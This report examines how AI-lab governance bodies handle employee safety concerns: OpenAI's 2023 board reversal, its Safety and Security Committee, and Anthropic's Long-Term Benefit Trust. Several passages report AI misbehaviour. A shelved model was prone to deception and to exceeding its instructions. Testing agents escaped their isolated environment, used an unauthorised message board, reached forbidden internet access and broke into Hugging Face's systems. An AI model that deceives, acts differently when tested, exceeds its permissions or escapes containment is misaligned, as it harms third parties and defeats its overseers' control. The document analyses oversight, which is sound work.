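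The directors' claim of a deliberative review has some basis, since Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). But he also described the dismissal as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. The board seems to have had months of material supporting Altman's dismissal but to have spent less than a day preparing for the consequences.

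Giving Microsoft more notice might have helped less than critics suppose. Microsoft took about a day to prepare a subsidiary for OpenAI's staff. If the directors had told Nadella a week earlier, he might have helped them arrange an orderly handover or used the week to stop them. The directors could have prepared a fuller explanation and found a lasting successor without telling him, but they did neither.

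### Equity and the share sale

Employees who expected OpenAI to collapse had a lot to lose. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although the actual amounts were probably very unequal. OpenAI was also planning a sale in which employees could turn some of their shares into cash, which went ahead after Altman returned.

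The signatories' stated reasons were that the directors lacked competence, judgement and care for the mission, and that the board had removed Murati as interim chief executive, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. People with a financial motive would probably give such reasons too, so the letter is only weak evidence of why they signed.

Better evidence comes from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later testified for Musk's side. According to an article reposted by SarkariForms, she signed because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). So some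 people who signed neither trusted Altman nor cared mainly about their shares, though nobody knows how many. Equity probably made the revolt larger, but it is the hardest of the suggested causes to measure, because few people will say under oath that they signed for money.

### Microsoft's offer to hire everyone

The employees' threat to resign was much more convincing because they had somewhere else to work. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for every OpenAI employee. Microsoft also had computing power and, as Nadella said in his Friday statement, full access under its contract to what it needed from OpenAI, so the staff could have continued much the same work there.

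Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but Nadella influenced who joined it. In the text messages of 21 November, he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, and later testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board.

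Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said that hiring OpenAI's people was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that he mainly feared losing them to a competitor. GeekWire also reports his testimony that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the talks about candidates, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have that legal right. But Microsoft's president had projected a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI, and by Tuesday the company was ready to employ nearly everyone the directors were supposed to oversee, so Nadella had leverage over the board without making any demands.

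Microsoft's offer to hire the staff also weakened the directors' most extreme option, which was to let OpenAI be destroyed. According to the staff letter, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the board had told executives that this would be consistent with the company's mission. A nonprofit might reasonably prefer closing a company to letting it do something dangerous. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued at a company with no nonprofit above it, and the directors would have given up their control without stopping the work.

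### Murati and Sutskever change sides

By Monday, the two people who had supplied most of the board's evidence were publicly demanding that its members resign. According to Field, Murati had been talking to Altman about his possible return while privately supporting his removal. She replied "Sam this is very bad" when he texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly.

Neither Sutskever nor Murati withdrew the evidence. At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times. They seem to have decided that the accusations were true but that acting on them had become too damaging.

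The three remaining directors still had a legal majority after Sutskever changed his mind, but they had lost their best witness. Staff might have believed him, as chief scientist, or the chief technology officer if either had described what they had seen. Both signed the staff letter early, and their names may have encouraged others, although hundreds of people signed within hours and many would probably have done so anyway.

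A researcher who brings a concern to a board may later be in Murati's position. Directors should find out beforehand whether their source would confirm the evidence in front of colleagues, and expect some to say no.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an independent review. Altman and Taylor write in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it. On 8 December 2023 they hired WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers examined the complaints that had reached the old board and other issues they found themselves.

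OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. Besides the board's haste and its accurate public statement, WilmerHale's findings were that:

- a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal;
- the directors were not acting on worries about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
- the board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

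OpenAI did not release the full report, according to OODA Loop. Taylor told reporters the review also concluded that the old board had acted in good faith. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

The published summary is less favourable to Altman than that result suggests. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal leaves open whether it justified dismissal, and the finding about discretion implies that a reasonable board could have either kept or dismissed him. The summary also contains no finding on whether he had misled the directors, which was the main charge against him. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers examined particular incidents and cleared him, or confirmed some of them but thought them too minor to require dismissal.

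The investigation into Altman's dismissal also had a problem of independence. Altman helped to choose who would oversee this inquiry into his own conduct, because the settlement he proposed on 21 November put Taylor in charge of it. He could not be sure of the result, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned him that Summers was "so mercurial" and would be deciding his future. But by March the committee was judging a chief executive whom the company had already rehired, and whose staff had threatened to resign over his dismissal and might do so again if he left.

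### Was safety a reason?

WilmerHale's statement about product safety seems to conflict with the former directors' accounts. Toner and McCauley complained in a 2024 essay that oversight of safety had weakened. McCauley later testified that directors doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the jury that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI. Peters reported that Murati testified that Altman had made a false statement about whether a model needed a safety review.

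Both accounts can be true. The directors dismissed Altman because they thought they could no longer trust what he told them, including about safety reviews. WilmerHale classed this as a loss of trust, and the former directors regard it as a safety problem too. None of the directors has said that they dismissed him because a particular product was dangerous.

The former directors' view seems more useful for judging a board as a recipient of employees' concerns. If an employee reports that an executive misdescribed a safety review, a lawyer could fairly classify the report as a complaint about candour and then state that nobody had raised a product safety concern. Readers of that statement would not know that the report involved a safety review.

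The choice of label may also have affected who joined the new board. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure OpenAI didn't "blow up". Campbell testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

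### Three readings of the reversal

Toner and McCauley take the episode as evidence that internal oversight can't reliably withstand financial pressure. Microsoft's offer, the employees' equity and the speed with which investors joined the effort to remove the board all support this view. But the directors would have had trouble even without the money. Professors own no shares in their university, yet they might well revolt if its trustees dismissed a popular president without explanation.

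On another reading, the board's power was sound but the directors used it badly. WilmerHale's findings about haste and Nadella's testimony both fit this reading. Platformer adds that the directors still kept Altman and Brockman off the new board, kept D'Angelo on it and obtained an investigation. But Altman was back on the board in less than four months. Even if the directors had handled the firing better, Microsoft would have been just as able to hire the staff. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees to stay, but nobody can say how many.

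Altman's defenders think the board was wrong and the staff corrected its mistake. Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal". The new board unanimously concluded that he and Brockman were the right leaders. It is in some ways healthy that four directors can't remove a company's leader on evidence few people have checked, and safety-minded directors can be as mistaken as anyone else.

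The order of events is evidence against this last reading. On 21 November, Altman agreed to return, more than two weeks before the board hired anyone to investigate. The employees who demanded his return had not seen Sutskever's memo, so although they may have been right about Altman, they could not have reached that view by weighing the evidence. A walkout could therefore reverse a correct board decision as quickly as a mistaken one.

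The directors probably lost so quickly and by so much because of their own mistakes, which were hard to recover from because of the money and Microsoft's offer. Even a better board would have needed some answer to the threat that the whole staff would leave.

### What the trial settled

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury in Musk's lawsuit rejected his claims because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not decide whose account of these events was right or whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. They also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and said that substantial evidence supported it. Musk's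 lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's victory does not establish whether he misled the board, nor would a victory for Musk have done so.

### What this means for a technical warning

Nobody asked OpenAI's board to delay a model during those five days, so the episode gives no direct evidence of what would happen if a researcher warned the directors about a dangerous release and they tried to stop it.

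The reversal shows that a board can be forced to undo a decision even while it keeps all its legal powers. No court overruled the directors, and no shareholder outvoted them. A researcher deciding whether to rely on a board should therefore consider not only its formal powers but also who would have to cooperate with its decision and what they would lose by doing so.

If the board delayed a release by two weeks for another test, engineers would keep their jobs, their leader and nearly all the value of their shares, so they would have much less reason to walk out. The pressure would be closer to that of 2023 if the board halted the company's main product indefinitely, or if the chief executive refused to obey and the directors had to use the power that failed them then, which was to dismiss him.

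A technical warning might also be easier to defend in public than a charge of dishonesty. OpenAI's staff could not check whether Altman had misled the board, but many of them could judge from test results whether a model behaved differently when it detected a test. That advantage disappears if the results are too dangerous to circulate or would identify the person who reported them. A researcher could reduce this problem by giving the directors a second version of the evidence that is safe to show the whole company.

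The case was unusual because OpenAI had a very popular chief executive, a pending share sale, and a rich partner willing to hire everyone within days. Another board might face none of these. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could also meet without the company's chief executive and decide against him. In May 2026 Taylor testified that seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). With so much overlap, a dispute between the nonprofit and the company might never come to a vote.

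## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

Six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and made him a member. He left the committee in September 2024. Since October 2025, agreements with two states have backed the committee's power to stop the release of a model. Little is public about how it has used that power, though its chair has testified to two formal requests for delay. In a serious incident in the summer of 2026, some staff saw warning signs weeks before the people in charge understood them.

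### A committee that began with the chief executive on it

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, the same month that Jan Leike left and complained about his safety team's resources. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety practices they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

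The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. It would have been a poor place to raise a concern about management. An employee who thought Altman was rushing a launch would have been complaining to a group that included Altman and could not delay the launch by itself.

The review led to a different committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, named Zico Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The post did not mention Altman's departure. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

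The new committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, although according to the post it held this authority "along with the full board", which still included Altman. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the authority as the committee's own.

In the September post, OpenAI also promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee would regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams. These meetings could correct a misleading briefing if the representatives felt free to contradict their bosses. Neither 2024 announcement described how an individual employee could reach the committee, though three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did write to it.

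### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose its October 2025 restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these promises. California's version is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it.

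Both documents require OpenAI Group PBC's directors to decide safety and security questions based only on the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's agreement applies the same rule to members of the Safety and Security Committee.

If delaying a launch by two weeks would lose OpenAI a large contract, its directors would have to ignore that loss, whereas Anthropic's directors could weigh such a loss against the danger of launching. But OpenAI's mission is vague enough that a director who wanted to launch could probably find a permitted reason. The director might argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

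It is also unclear when the rule applies. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, according to Not For Private Gain. The group asks, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. An employee worried about a military use of a model can't tell whether the committee would consider the concern part of its job.

The committee's power over releases is clearer. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. The committee can therefore act on a concern that OpenAI's safety policy tests for the wrong thing, even if the company has followed the policy. OpenAI's staff may not know about this power, because the company's main policy on when a model is safe to release, the Preparedness Framework, dated from April 2025 and still did not mention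 it in early September 2026.

The California agreement also requires a contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the company to give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general gets a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement does not say that the attorney general can veto the change. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

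Critics disagreed about the value of the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

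### Nine directors on both boards

Both attorneys general wanted less overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. The SSC's chair sat only on the Foundation's board, and the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who did the same.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In early September Not For Private Gain complained that, ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who is not a director of the company, to its board.

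The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI may have timed it for public relations, when its safety practices were being criticized. That may be partly right, but the deadline for appointing someone was only about six weeks away, and OpenAI's talks with a candidate who held a government job had probably begun before the September complaint.

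Under California's wording, "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. That person would have had to give up a seat on the company's board, which would have reduced the number of people on both. It could also mean anyone serving when the year ended, in which case Christiano qualifies. The *Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that he does.

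His arrival did little to separate the boards, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both. If the SSC blocked a launch that the company wanted, these nine could presumably replace the committee's members, because they form a large majority of the board it belongs to. The California agreement requires the Foundation to give notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change in its membership.

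Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer, who could advise it in a dispute with the company.

### The members and their other ties

If nobody has left since Christiano joined, the SSC has five members. The last column of the table comes from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 list of directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A director who isn't on the list may still have such ties.

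| Member | Other work | Position on the company's board | Tie on the critics' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | Director | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director | None |
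| Paul Christiano | Adviser at a US government AI centre | Observer | Joined after the list came out |

Three of the five are therefore directors of the company whose launches they review, and could outvote the other two. D'Angelo has the most obvious conflict of interest. He runs a customer of OpenAI and owns equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement, according to the *Report Card*. The mission-only rule forbids him to take these interests into account, but nobody can observe whether he does. But he was also one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, so he has shown that he will act against the chief executive.

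As observers on the company's board, Kolter and Christiano owe no duties to its stockholders. The California agreement gives Kolter the right to attend every meeting of that board and its committees, but the OpenAI Foundation does not specify which meetings or papers Christiano's role covers.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at CAISI from "all OpenAI-related matters" and from all model evaluations. The recusal seems to apply only to his government work, leaving him free to take part in everything the SSC does. The footnote does not say what he would do on the SSC if a question involved CAISI, such as a disagreement with it over how dangerous a model was.

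SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, but a letter to Christiano as an OpenAI director probably wouldn't count as such a report. The recusal would also keep him from acting on the letter at CAISI.

He also led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. This may make him more sympathetic to the company, but it also means he knows how its research teams work and what to ask them. His stated reasons for joining suggest that he does not assume OpenAI is safe.

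### Two formal requests for delay

In May 2026 Kolter answered the question he had declined to answer the previous November, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript. He said that many other times the committee's questions or requests for more data before its final review had delayed a model, and that the company had not pushed back.

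Kolter's statement that the committee delayed some models is the best public evidence that an AI company's safety committee does more than approve what management brings to it. It also weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so the delays could have been as minor as three days over a missing document or as serious as two months over a dangerous capability.

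Executives may not have resisted because they accept that the committee has the final say, which is how the system should work, or because the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Kolter's testimony doesn't show what would happen if executives fought back, as Altman and OpenAI's staff did in 2023. It is therefore consistent with the sceptics' view that no internal body can withstand heavy financial pressure.

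The informal delays may be more useful to an employee than the formal ones. A researcher with three odd transcripts and a week before launch probably can't persuade five directors to block a model. Persuading one of them to ask for another test before the final review would be much easier, and Kolter says such requests have held up releases.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding its instructions while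 pursuing a task.

It is not publicly known whether the SSC had any part in this. Jain or other executives may have cancelled the release before it reached the committee. The committee may have privately asked for the cancellation, which would fit Kolter's remarks about confidentiality. Or executives may have cancelled the release because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the SSC would deserve some credit even if it never discussed the model.

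The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence about the committee, whose view matters most to an employee when executives disagree with the safety team. OpenAI's own head of safety systems publicly defended the decision in September. The case doesn't show whether the committee would overrule a manager who thinks the test results are fine, which a researcher working under that manager needs to know.

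Jackson credits OpenAI for what looked like a unilateral decision, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Proof that the SSC made the decision would only partly address this objection, since most of the committee's members are also OpenAI directors.

### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a useful test of whether information reaches the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for much of what its staff noticed. Not For Private Gain adds two more dates, and OpenAI (2026), the company's first public statement on the incident, mentions the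 SSC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What is known about escalation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the problems in July were unaware of the message board | OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test was not required | Not For Private Gain |
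| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew of, but nobody yet understood the wider implications | OpenAI |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI has not said whether the SSC knew | Not For Private Gain |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice | OpenAI |
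| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and trace the break-in to its agents | Staff began stopping the tests | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The company said it was regularly briefing the SSC | OpenAI |

The first public sign that the committee knew anything came about eight weeks after a team saw the warning signs and about ten days after the break-in. The directors may have heard earlier. According to the statement of 21 July, the company was briefing them on its new security controls, but the statement does not specify when the briefings began or whether anyone had told them about the events of May and June.

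The team that saw the message board in May had the important information but apparently did not see how serious it was. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July had the authority to keep the tests off but did not know what the team knew. As far as they could tell, they had repaired a faulty service and could safely restart. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone hid the problem, but the company admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident, and that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

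The SSC's powers were of no use while this was going on, unless it knew more than OpenAI has disclosed. Its authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have asked the company to keep the tests off in July. But the briefings OpenAI promised it in 2024 were about major releases. The model behind most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch review would have brought it to the committee's attention. An employee worried about a model still in training or testing can't assume the directors will learn of the problem through their routine work.

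SB 53's quarterly reports to directors might not have helped either. They cover concerns that employees formally raise, and the team in May seems to have noticed something odd but not treated it as a danger to report. Even a concern raised in late May might not have reached the directors until late August. Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that other staff knew things the committee might have wanted to hear.

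OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules might well have stopped the tests before the break-in. OpenAI's August account of the rules does not mention the SSC, so it is unclear when a serious alert would reach a director.

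### The committee's part in the investigation

OpenAI told Fortune that outside advisers were helping with its review of the incident and that the SSC was overseeing it (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). A full review should establish whether the committee itself had received earlier warnings and what it did with them. The committee's members are poorly placed to oversee that part, although a safety committee is otherwise the natural body to oversee such a review. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation, but it dealt with the models' behaviour.

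OpenAI also paused some of its training after the incident. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on 26 August, and Not For Private Gain says OpenAI restarted the run two days later. The SSC's approval right appears to cover a decision to restart training after a break-in, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee approved the restart.

Outside investigators may be able to fill these gaps. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, calling OpenAI's handling "reckless" and complaining that many important details were redacted from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The *Report Card* adds that California's attorney general is investigating the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on OpenAI's safety incidents in October. The committee's papers, if any of these investigators obtains them,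 would show when the directors first heard about the message board.

### Part-time directors without their own staff

All SSC members serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give out grants and run the organisation, and by September it still had no chief executive of its own. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee if it could hire staff. He later signed Not For Private Gain's September report.

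A small staff could answer anonymous messages to the SSC, ask the senders for test logs and explain the results to the directors before a launch. They could also talk regularly to research teams, and might have heard about the message board in May. Without a staff, Kolter and Christiano have to do this work themselves or ask the company's employees to do it. The California agreement entitles the Foundation to free help from the company, but the careers of employees on loan still depend on OpenAI's managers.

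OpenAI does not seem to have directly answered the criticism about staff. It came closest in May 2026, when a lawyer asked Taylor during testimony whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor said the company does the research and "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His answer is reasonable on who should run experiments, but it is a poor reply to the critics, who want people able to check the company's work and point out that the Foundation promised to oversee it.

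OpenAI could also point to the outside security experts and meetings with safety teams mentioned in its 2024 announcements as other help for the committee. Christiano can probably read a test report as well as any employee the committee might hire, but he has at least one other job, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many hours he or Kolter can give to the committee.

### The annual mission report

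The California agreement requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had published none by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has published one since. The agreement sets no date for the first report, but critics expected it around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October.

Not For Private Gain proposed eight subjects for the report. Several would help an employee judge whether the SSC is a good recipient for concerns: what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee has delayed models, what staff and money it has, and how it learned of incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI could disclose most of this without revealing anything dangerous about its models. But the agreement does not require the report to cover any of the eight subjects, so OpenAI could write only about grants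 and new products and not mention the committee.

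## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't stop a release themselves, so an employee who brings them a concern is asking them to persuade or replace the company's directors.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned about five weeks later, and the Trust went without a majority for at least four months. In October the company filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing changed the answer to the old question of who can overrule the Trust.

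### How the Trust gets its power

The Trust elects directors through its Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023. The stock pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business. Anthropic called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder". The trustees, who gain nothing when the share price rises, now control most of the board's seats.

The Trust's right to elect directors grew in steps tied to dates and to how much money the company had raised. The trustees were due to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it started slowly because it wanted a chance to correct an untested design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and needs more checks as it grows and affects more outsiders.

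*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. In 2023, the company expected them to focus on rare events with very large consequences rather than ordinary commercial decisions. It gave the example of ensuring that the company's leaders have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival gets to market first.

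The company must also notify the Trust before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The provisions that Anthropic and loops describe only require notice, so the trustees would probably have to block decisions through the directors they elect.

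### The trustees and the directors they elect

The Trust has five seats. Four had occupants in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee left.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
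- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

None of them is a director. The next table, based on loops, shows who held the seven board seats on 7 October, before the listing, and who elected them. Some of the roles come from KSL.

| Director | Role | Elected by |
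|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis; safety and risk committee | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official; safety and risk committee | The Trust (inferred) |
| Empty seat | Held by Jay Kreps until May | The Trust |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common stockholders |
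| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic; chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' director | Preferred stockholders |

Outsiders had to infer some of the Trust's appointments to the board. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, it said that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority but did not name them. The February announcement of Liddell's appointment had not mentioned the Trust, and loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had appointed him. Kingston, a business ethics professor, first made the same inference in a forum comment, then decided it was more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The Trust probably did appoint Liddell, since the charter gave common stockholders two seats and the Amodeis are the obvious people to hold them. Still, an employee deciding which director to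 approach shouldn't have to deduce which ones the Trust chose.

Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and nobody had replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided any vote on which the two groups split for at least four and a half months. It isn't known whether the board had such a vote. The Trust's directors had a majority of only one, so a single departure was enough to end it, and the trustees seem to have had no replacement ready.

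### Independent of whom?

On paper, Anthropic's trustees are further from management than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. They will not have voted on the decision an employee complains about, and they own no shares that would lose value if Anthropic changed course.

The trustees are less separate from the company in other ways. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the company has a right to be consulted, so management can object to a candidate before the vote, though the trustees can presumably ignore the objection.

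A harder problem is that a trustee can later take a job at the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. If an employee had written to him in July to complain about the company's leaders, he would have been working with those leaders a month later.

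There is no sign that Cuéllar handled anything badly, and it's easy to see why Anthropic wanted him. But a rule against owning shares does little about a trustee who might want a job at the company. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the one in January mentions a waiting period before a trustee can join. A wait of a year or two would burden Anthropic little and would make the trustees' lack of a financial stake more convincing.

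### Would the trustees understand a technical warning?

The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Kingston quotes a critic of the Trust, Zach Stein-Perlman, who worried that nobody with similar expertise had replaced its two AI safety experts. When Kingston commented, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about that danger.

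Stubbs has since improved matters somewhat. He has spent his career judging difficult measurements, uses AI in his own research, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted results when a model gives different answers to the same question. A researcher with three odd transcripts could usefully discuss with him how much they prove. He would probably need help to judge whether an alignment test measures what it is meant to measure.

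Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be partly deliberate, since the trustees' main job is to pick good directors, and people who have run large organisations are likely to do that better than researchers. But the directors they have picked aren't alignment specialists either, so a technical concern could go from a manager to the trustees without reaching anyone outside management who could assess it without help.

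### The override and the reasons for it

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay first published on the site AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Anthropic had not published the details. The essay argued that the company therefore had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

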